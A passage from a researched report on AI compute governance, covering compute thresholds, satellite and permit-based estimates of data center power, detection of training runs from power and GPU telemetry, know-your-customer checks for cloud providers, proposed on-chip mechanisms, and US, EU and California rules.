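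The remaining recommendation is to review the rules at least once a year. When Sastry and colleagues published their paper in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Colossus 2 could now perform that many operations in a day. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can change the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

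Raising a compute threshold carries a risk, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability. A model just below the new threshold could be more capable than the models the old threshold was meant to catch. This matters little if the main danger comes from whichever models are the most advanced at the time. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a biological weapon, each increase could exempt more models with that ability.

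## What can outsiders find out about a data center?

A compute threshold works only if companies report truthfully, so it matters how much outsiders can check without the companies' help. Researchers and journalists can find many of the largest data centers, follow their construction and estimate their power capacity, usually to within a factor of 1.4. Learning who is using the chips, and for what, is much harder.

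### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually first hears of a site through news reports, company announcements, social media or existing databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there looked like those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The researchers also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio.

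From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Three features together set it apart:

- Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof. It usually looks like rectangular boxes with fans on top.
- Backup generators form a row of long boxes, without fans, beside the building.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the US it is usually a gray slab with transformers and cables on it, but in China it is often inside its own building.

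Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, with pixels 10 meters wide, can show land clearing and new buildings. Counting cooling fans requires pixels about 30 centimeters wide or smaller, and a recent image that sharp can cost a few hundred to several thousand dollars.

Permits can reveal details that images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and power of its generators. The application may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Companies often install enough backup power for the whole site, so the generators' total capacity suggests how much electricity the site can use. This clue is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI sites have much less backup power than they need at full load. Permits also describe plans, which may change, and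 many local governments don't publish them online.

### Checking what companies say

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. In October 2024, Khazna said construction had begun, and an image from the day before shows disturbed ground. In April 2025, it said the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its completion date from 2025 to December 2026.

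Outsiders have also caught a company exceeding a legal limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It got approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. A limit on chips would be harder to check this way because chips, unlike turbines, are kept indoors.

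### From fans to chips

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so the size of its cooling system indicates how much power it can use. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The capacity per unit leads to IT power in two steps:

1. Cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units
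2. IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1 because the system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by other computing equipment. It then uses the chips' speed to convert that number into H100-equivalents.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, every 3 gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the estimate. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power. For Google, total facility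 power is about 1.2 times IT power, so the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 MW. The permit confirms the cooling capacity but not the number of chips.

Epoch AI has six sources on the power capacity of Stargate Abilene, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI considers 147 MW the most trustworthy. Dividing that by Epoch AI's default overhead factor of 1.4 leaves 105 MW for computing equipment. At Colossus 2, Nvidia's GB200 processors need about 2.2 kW each, including servers and other computing equipment. If the Abilene buildings use the same processors, each building can power about 48,000 of them, equivalent to 122,000 H100s. Eight such buildings would have about 980,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 1.02 million.

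Outsiders often don't know which chips a data center uses. In those cases, Epoch AI assumes that a new building contains whatever chips its owner was buying about three months earlier. It assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025. Guessing the wrong chip could cause a larger error than miscounting a fan, because a megawatt supports several times as much compute with Nvidia's newest racks as with H100s. Growth in power also understates growth in compute, because hardware is becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven.

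### How accurate and complete are the estimates?

Product specifications suggest that a cooling system's true capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons probably make the model look better than it is, because Epoch AI used the same data to adjust it. The factor of 1.4, which Epoch AI expects to cover 80% of its IT power figures, is therefore a safer guide.

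For Colossus 2, an error of a factor of 1.4 would put the site's power anywhere from about 890 to 1,740 MW. The site could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a day, so even with an error this large, it's clear that it could carry out a very large run. The error would matter if a law capped each site's power or compute, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a site near the cap was above or below it.

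Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. That was obviously too much for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

Coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI tracked 13 sites, all in the US, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By late November 2026, it tracked 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. On December 3, it estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

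Some of the other half may be missing only because Epoch AI prioritizes the biggest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But Epoch AI says that some sites are too obscure for it to find any mention of, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

### A test outside the United States

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the same method to a site in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. Land clearing began in three zones in October 2023. Two later had enough cooling for AI, but the third didn't, so Epoch AI doesn't count it. The table shows how the researchers judged when each building began to operate.

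| Date of image | What it shows | IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 is complete, and its cooling fans are turning | 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Water vapor rises from Building 1's cooling towers but not from Building 4's, where a crane is still at work | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4's fans are turning, and cars are parked outside | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5's fans are turning | 170 MW |

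A still satellite image can show that a fan is moving because the camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so the moving blades leave colored traces. For Building 2, Epoch AI also used a local government announcement that the company had filed for acceptance of the completed building in September 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months to install servers and expects the building to start operating in late December.

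The estimated 170 MW supports only about 81,000 H100-equivalents. In late November 2026, Horinger had about 14% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 5.5% of its compute. An observer who counted fans and assumed Nvidia's latest chips would have greatly overestimated Huawei's compute there. Epoch AI instead assumes two models of Huawei's own Ascend chips. It also lowers its chip count because only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly in use. If all of Horinger's racks were full, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents, and an observer can't tell from satellite images which figure is right.

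Official statistics can also help outsiders estimate how much data center capacity a place has. In the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab, data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 MW and 85.2% more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes one site there with 221 MW of IT power. Even at full capacity for all six months, that site would have used only about a third of the electricity, so the city must have a lot of other data center capacity. The statistic doesn't show how much of that capacity is for AI.

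### Sites too small for satellites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites work well for detecting sites above about 10 MW and much less well below that. A 10 MW data center fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

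The 10 MW limit comes from a single test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer used a computer program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. A more determined search might do better, but better chips let a site of any given size do more training. A 10 MW site could hold roughly 10,000 H100s or, with Nvidia's newest racks, about 35,000 H100-equivalents. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs 16,000 H100s for 90 days, so a site with the newest racks could carry it out and still be small enough that satellites might miss it.

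Some large sites are also hard to measure. A standard Amazon data center can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as racks use more power.

Electricity companies could help find small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied how a site with 16 H100s would look in US electricity data. It would draw about 26 kilowatts, including cooling, which is about what 20 homes use. Such a site would take about 250 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by itself, so these sites matter only if many of them train a model together.

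High electricity consumption alone would flag far too many buildings. A government survey suggests that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the US use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Parshall adds a second test, the load factor, which is average consumption divided by peak consumption. It is typically about 0.5 for a business that closes at night and would be close to 1 for a site that trains AI models around the clock.

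Very few ordinary buildings have such steady consumption. Of 796 buildings with measured data, 6 (0.8%) had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the national building stock, about 7.5 out of 492,000 did (0.002%). Among 492,000 buildings, the first rate would produce about 3,700 false leads and the second about eight. The true number is uncertain because the measured buildings weren't a representative sample and the model may leave out unusual buildings. Both figures are for buildings that use at least 50 kilowatts on average, about twice as much as the 16-chip site.

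A small site is harder to find if it shares a meter with a larger customer. Parshall estimates that a simple search for jumps in monthly consumption would miss 17 to 26% of sites when the other customer uses one to five times as much power as the site. Metering further up the line only partly solves the problem. At one substation meter Parshall examined, with a load of about 1 megawatt, ordinary daytime changes of 30 to 53 kilowatts could hide a 26-kilowatt site switching on. At night, the same 26-kilowatt increase was seven to eight times the usual variation.

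A power company has found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the electricity flowing into parts of its network with the readings from customers' meters, which helped it reduce theft by more than 80%. Cannabis growers were responsible for most of the theft, and Parshall estimates that a typical growing site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. But this comparison detects electricity that isn't metered, so it would miss an AI site that paid for its electricity. A search for AI sites would have to rely more on patterns of consumption, and other customers can have similar patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten note that refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also use electricity steadily.

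### Can power use reveal training?

Faster measurements might show what a known site is doing. In synchronous training, chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients, so a site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference for many users has no steady rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could distinguish training from inference.

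The rhythm of a real training run can drift when, for example, chips overheat or network links become congested, so a search for one fixed frequency can miss the run. Kimpson and colleagues divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure the strength of each frequency in every piece. Their program then searches for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

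They tested the program on simulated data, with 200 five-minute recordings of a large training run and 200 with inference in its place. Both sets included smaller training jobs in the background. They set the program to raise a false alarm in 1% of the recordings without the large run. It then detected every run with a steady rhythm and 96% of those with the most drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

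A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for continuous monitoring, since a day contains 288 five-minute periods and an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings into a single test gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run.

These results may not hold at a real data center. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against real data. The program also searches only for rhythms that repeat every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Steps in Meta's 100,000-GPU runs last about 20 seconds, and Parshall describes a recording of a much smaller job on 16 H100s that pulses every 10 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say the program could search for slower rhythms if it analyzed longer pieces, but they haven't tested this.

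Even a correct detection would show only that something at the site has a regular rhythm. Large batches of inference and computing unrelated to AI can have one too. At a site allowed to do small training runs, the meter wouldn't show whether a run was above the legal limit. An alarm could justify questions or an inspection, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had broken a rule.

This method also needs better data than outsiders normally have. The meter must take at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Ordinary commercial meters usually record only the total for each 15 minutes, so someone would have to install a suitable meter, with the operator's consent or under a legal order.

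Operators who want to avoid detection can weaken many of these signals, but doing so often has drawbacks. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the most successful strategy went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13% of runs, and in a small experiment it required 93% more compute.

### Who is using the chips?

Images of a data center don't show who owns or uses the chips inside. Epoch AI can tell how much cooling the VNET site in Ulanqab has, but it says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips there. Outsiders learned that Anthropic had taken over Colossus 1 from news reports and financial filings, not from images.

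Images also show little about how hard the chips are working, because cooling equipment indicates only a site's capacity. Thermal images might help, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests studying those from HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters. They could show whether a building was giving off a lot of heat, but both a training run and a busy chatbot can produce that heat.

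Epoch AI notes that the agreements between AI developers and cloud companies for a given data center are often secret. Without them, outsiders can't add up the compute that one developer has used across several sites, even if they know the size of every building. The cloud companies' billing records would show who rents what.

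## What can a compute provider check, and what can it enforce?

Compute providers know who rents their chips, so Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use them to help check on AI developers. Providers would secure models and hardware, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by limiting or ending service. They already do part of this work for their own reasons.

| Role | What providers already do | What would be new |
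|---|---|---|
| Securing | Guard buildings, run firewalls, keep customers' work separate | Standards meant to stop state-backed hackers |
| Keeping records | Record customers, chips and hours for billing and fraud prevention | Keep what regulators need, and report the largest training runs |
| Verifying | Collect customers' details and monitor the hardware | Investigate who owns the customer, and test what it says about its work |
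| Enforcing | Suspend accounts that break the terms of service | Refuse or stop work that breaks an AI law |

### Securing models and keeping records

Security matters because neither the developer nor the provider can stop a thief from running a stolen model elsewhere. Providers protect the building, the network and the hardware's built-in software. Customers handle the rest, such as deciding which employees can open the files. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful customer of a careful provider is well protected against most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not against state-backed hacking groups.

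US rules already require data centers that handle health records or arms-related data to take special precautions. A legal security standard for sites that can train the most advanced models would be new. A provider that improved its security would protect all its customers, though it couldn't make up for a developer's own carelessness.

Record keeping would require the least change because providers already store names, payment details, hardware orders and hours of use. Many also log power draw and network traffic to keep the equipment running. Regulators could use anonymous totals to follow national trends in compute. After an accident or crime involving an AI model, they could request one customer's records to find out who had trained or run it. Heim and colleagues propose that, in many cases, providers keep the records and hand them over only in response to a legal demand. A law could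 also require providers to report very large training runs automatically.

### Knowing the customer

Records are of little use if a customer can hide behind a shell company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) therefore proposes detailed identity checks modeled on those of banks.

A provider would first collect details about the customer, including its legal status, address, directors and tax number. It would then identify the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, record their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers, and check the answers against official registries. The customer would also have to say what it wanted the compute for. Where relevant, the provider would look into anyone the customer planned to rent the compute to. This matters when capacity is rented twice,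 as when Microsoft rents chips from a specialist cloud for its own customers.

The checks would apply only above a threshold, set in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models like GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would instead cover foreign customers of any size but no domestic ones.

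The provider would keep most of the information and tell the government only about customers that matched an official "high-risk" profile. The criteria might include being on a sanctions or export control list, having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear sources of money, or requesting significantly more compute than developers typically use for leading models. An ordinary US developer planning a record-breaking training run could meet the last criterion, but otherwise the government wouldn't automatically learn of its work.

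Banking also shows that reporting rules can fail without enforcement. US regulators didn't enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports and to more evasion by customers. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Checks on compute customers should cost far less because few customers would be above the threshold.

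### What 35 million chip-hours can show

A provider could use its billing records to estimate when a customer is nearing a threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is about 35 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. Egan and Heim suggest that the provider set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the identity checks, the provider would cut off its access. The table shows how long before the threshold each warning would come if the customer used all its chips continuously.

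| H100-equivalents rented | 50% warning | 80% warning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year |
| 16,000 | 46 days | 73 days | 91 days |
| 100,000 | 7 days | 12 days | 15 days |
| 1.1 million | 16 hours | 26 hours | 32 hours |

With 4,000 chips, the provider would have months to investigate. With 1.1 million chips, roughly the number in Colossus 2 in mid-2026, it would have six hours between the second warning and the threshold. That is too little time to find out who owns a company, so the provider would have to complete its checks on the largest customers before granting access. Egan and Heim consider this realistic, because customers usually have to negotiate such large orders with a sales team.

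Suppose a customer rented 100,000 H100s for 15 days. The provider knows from its billing records who paid, which chips they used and when. It can also calculate an upper limit on the size of any training run on those chips. Even at full theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers, they couldn't have performed more than 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time. Heim and colleagues call such estimates "compute accounting".

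But the bill would be the same for one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten runs a tenth of that size, or two weeks of answering chatbot questions. The chips might also have been idle for much of the time. Egan and Heim note that even if all the work went into developing one model, the total may be two to four times the compute of the training run itself, because developers try many versions. The bill also doesn't show what data the customer used, what the model can do, or how much compute the customer rented elsewhere.

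The conversion from hours to FLOP is also uncertain. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours, nearly four times the figure used here. They assumed a utilization of 34%. If they also assumed 16-bit numbers, which halve the chip's peak speed, the two assumptions together would explain a factor of about 2.4, but not the rest. A regulation would have to specify the conversion, or two providers could reach different conclusions about the same customer.

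Providers can narrow the range with measurements from the hardware. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute, and the traffic between servers shows which ones are working on the same job. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total. A customer that rented 100,000 chips for five days would get only a third of the way to the threshold, but its rate of use would show that it could quickly cover the rest with another provider.

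### Telling training from other work

A provider can detect signs of training without reading the customer's code or data. Because training involves calculating gradients, it takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips stay about equally busy for long periods, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

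In earlier research, a program trained on data from an MIT computing cluster identified which of ten types of model an AI workload came from with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues cautioned that commercial data centers have more varied hardware and software. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead the provider to report an innocent customer.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be detected when customers try to hide it. Their program uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work.

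The researchers then tried 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested the program on each disguise after training it on the other 19, and its accuracy averaged 92%. The hardest disguise, designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the program worked, reduced detection to 43%. It used LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small number of added parameters, and hid those updates among large amounts of inference. Developers use LoRA to adapt existing models, so this result is weak evidence about whether they could hide the training of a large new one. Training on several chips at once was easier to detect, with a success rate of at least 99.6%, but the tests used servers with no more than eight chips.

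These readings come from software, so anyone who controls the software can falsify them. The provider usually controls it, but some customers rent "bare metal" servers and run all the software themselves, so the provider controls only the network.

A probe outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the parameters. The drop occurs because memory speed limits this step.

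Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69%. They tested the program on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the fourth, LoRA mixed with inference, it initially detected 48 to 88%, depending on the model. A rule based on the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The results are strong but come from a single chip.

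A provider could mistake reinforcement learning for inference even if nobody is trying to hide the training. When INTELLECT-2 was trained this way, about 80% of the compute went to generating attempts, which is inference. A program that looks at each chip separately would probably label most of a run like this as inference, and the provider would greatly underestimate the training compute. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings don't include reinforcement learning.

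How much the errors matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If a provider screened 1,000 large jobs that weren't training, a 3% error rate would mean about 30 false alarms. That would be unacceptable if each alarm shut down a customer's work, but manageable if each one only led to a phone call. Heim and colleagues propose something close to the second option. Customers would declare what they were doing, the provider would check the declarations automatically, and staff would follow up on unclear cases.

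### What the chips themselves could add

A provider can't currently verify things such as the training data or the results of a safety test without seeing the customer's code or data. New chip features might let it do so without that access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. It rates billing records and the power to suspend accounts as already deployable, and customer identity checks as achievable in the near term. Most of the mechanisms that depend on the chip need more research.

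| Mechanism | What it would add | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Evidence that a chip is where its owner says it is | Near-term, using software |
| Operation meter on the chip | A count of FLOP that doesn't rely on anyone's report | Needs research and development |
| Signed statement about a job | Proof of one fact about the work, without revealing the rest | Needs research and development |
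| Verifiable training record | Evidence of how a model was trained | Needs research and development |
| License with an off-switch | A chip that stops working unless an authority renews its license | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval | A training run that can't start until several parties sign | Speculative |

To check a chip's location, servers at known places send it a challenge that only it can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. A few dozen servers would be enough, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years. The check could show whether a provider's chips had left the country, but not what they were being used for.

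The cheapest way to count operations on a chip is to adapt the counters that Nvidia's chips already have, but engineers designed these to find faults, not to resist tampering. Another proposal would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with its own allowance of computation. Ten thousand of them, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up only 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. A third design puts the AI chip and a separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof enclosure.

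Time is a bigger obstacle to on-chip mechanisms than space on the chip. The paper cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between about 2032 and 2034.

Signed statements would use a protected area of the chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. A developer could prove, for example, that it had run a certain safety test and got a certain result, while keeping the model secret. The H100 has such an area, but the paper reports that the technology didn't yet support jobs running on several GPUs, which rules out all large training runs. The same protection makes it harder for a provider to see what a customer is doing. A rule would therefore have to require the customer to produce the statements, since the provider couldn't get the facts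 any other way.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, which inspectors could later look for on a sample of chips. Spreading a run over more chips wouldn't help a developer escape detection, because the total chip-time would stay the same, and so would the expected number of snapshots. The snapshots would be on more chips, so inspectors would be at least as likely to find one.

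A chip could require a license and stop working, or slow to 1% of its normal speed, when the license expires. A provider doesn't need this to control its customers, since it can already close their accounts. It would be more useful to a government dealing with a provider that refused to cooperate.

### Refusing or ending service

Providers can limit, slow down or end a customer's access. Heim and colleagues consider this highly feasible because providers already do it. A legal duty to restrict access would be new. For instance, a provider might have to withhold the compute needed for a very large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

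Refusing service before a training run starts is more practical than interrupting it. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes only 32 hours on 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so a regulator would have to notice a violation, reach a decision and contact the provider within that time.

A case unrelated to AI training shows how a provider might end service to a powerful customer. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said its terms of service prohibited such use and asked a law firm to conduct a review. Seven weeks after the report, Microsoft's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

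Microsoft could therefore end particular services without cutting off the whole ministry. But it began the review because of a newspaper report and took several weeks to decide. A provider enforcing a limit on training would need its own way to detect violations and would have to act much faster.

Stopping one particular model is harder than closing an account. Unless the provider can see the customer's code or data, it can't tell which model is running. If it closes a large developer's account, it may also shut down products that millions of people use. Once someone has downloaded a model, they may be able to run it without any large cloud company. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that rules for providers are necessary but, for this reason, insufficient.

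### Privacy and trade secrets

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules. It also questions whether monitoring users' activity at the required scale would be legal and commercially viable. Heim and colleagues reply that their proposal covers only a small number of companies. Privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals and restrict company data less. This is a good answer for chip-hours and network traffic, but a weaker one for identity checks, because the home addresses and birth dates of a company's owners are personal data.

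Technical measurements can also expose companies' trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp mention research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and parameters. A probe that takes millions of readings a second may therefore collect much more than is needed to tell whether a workload is training. Readings taken once a second probably reveal less, and Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that they are often enough to identify training. Regulators could also forbid providers to use the data for anything else, though customers would find it hard to check whether providers complied.

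### Providers with their own interests

A provider may be reluctant to report a customer it has invested in or depends on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and SpaceX would lose $1.25 billion a month if it stopped serving Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that close financial ties give a provider and its customer an incentive to collude on false reports. They suggest closer outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, operating licenses for providers and, if necessary, limits on such partnerships. Regulators could also inspect providers without warning and compare their records with chip sales.

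The opposite problem can arise when the provider competes with its customer. The provider could use compliance checks to learn about the customer's plans, or be too quick to suspend the customer's service. A duty to monitor customers would give it a legal excuse to look more closely. One remedy would be to send the sensitive data to an independent auditor and have the provider carry out only the final instructions.

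Even an honest provider would gain power over who can develop AI. Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and a developer refused by all five would struggle to train a leading model. When Smith announced the end of services to the Israeli unit, he wrote that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers." Private companies normally make such choices themselves, but that isn't a fair way to decide who may develop AI. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer can lose access, a clear division of authority between government and companies, and an appeals process. They acknowledge that compliance costs could keep smaller providers out of the market and further strengthen the largest.

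### Customers with several providers, or none

A developer can split its work among providers so that none sees a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues consider this impractical for the most advanced models, because each generation typically needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current level, the developer would need more than ten large providers. The argument is weaker for smaller runs. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a run the size of Grok 4's would need at least six providers, but one of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need only two. Using two providers isn't suspicious in itself, since Anthropic uses several for ordinary business reasons.

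Providers could compare their records, but US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing information about customers. Egan and Heim point out that US authorities have accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats, and they recommend similar guidance for compute. Two providers can also use cryptographic methods to find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Or each provider could report its large customers to the government, which would add up each customer's use across providers. Neither comparing records nor reporting to the government works if one of the providers is in a country that doesn't take part.

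Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use their own data centers, so they have no separate provider to check them. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs and direct inspections, and compare the problem to supervising companies that run their own banks.

Technical checks are also harder in this case, because the developer controls the machines. Rahman and Tajdari's method would work only if the chips protected their readings from tampering, signed them, and confirmed that nobody had altered the monitoring software. Power meters like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated don't depend on the developer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe gives more detail, but someone has to attach it to the chip and probably guard it afterward. At a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, inspectors could realistically do this for only a sample, and they, not the developer, would have to choose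 it.

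## Which laws have put duties on data centers for the sake of AI safety?

Compute providers that check a large customer's identity or stop its work today mostly do so under their own terms of service. Governments have tried several times to make such checks compulsory, but few attempts have lasted. Of the duties now in force, the closest to a rule for data centers are US export controls, which concern who uses the chips and not whether the resulting models are safe. The main AI safety laws, in the European Union and California, bind developers rather than data centers.

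| Measure | Trigger | Whom it binds | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | A cluster of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second; a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Holders of clusters; developers | Defense Production Act | Ended January 2025 |
| Cloud customer rule (2024) | A foreign customer; a large training run by one | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Proposal only |
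| AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | Chip exports above set amounts | Exporters; data centers with trusted status | Export Control Reform Act | Never enforced; mostly repealed November 2026 |
| China chip rule (2026) | Export of mid-range AI chips to China | Exporters, with conditions on the receiving site | Export Control Reform Act | In force |
| Remote access rule (2026) | Compute equal to about 760 H100s for Chinese and certain other companies | Exporters and anyone who later transfers the chips or changes their use | Export Control Reform Act | In force since November 19, 2026 |
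| EU AI Act (2024) | A model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Developers | EU treaty powers over the single market | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Developers | State law | In force |

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the federal government where it was and how much computing power it had. The order provisionally defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023).

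The order didn't specify a number format for its threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. With 8-bit numbers, the threshold is about 50,500 H100s, or only about 25,000 at Nvidia's advertised speed, which assumes sparsity. With 16-bit numbers, it is about 101,000. A company with 60,000 H100s could therefore have argued that it was above or below the threshold. The cluster that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4 was well below all three figures, so the order was aimed at the next generation of sites.

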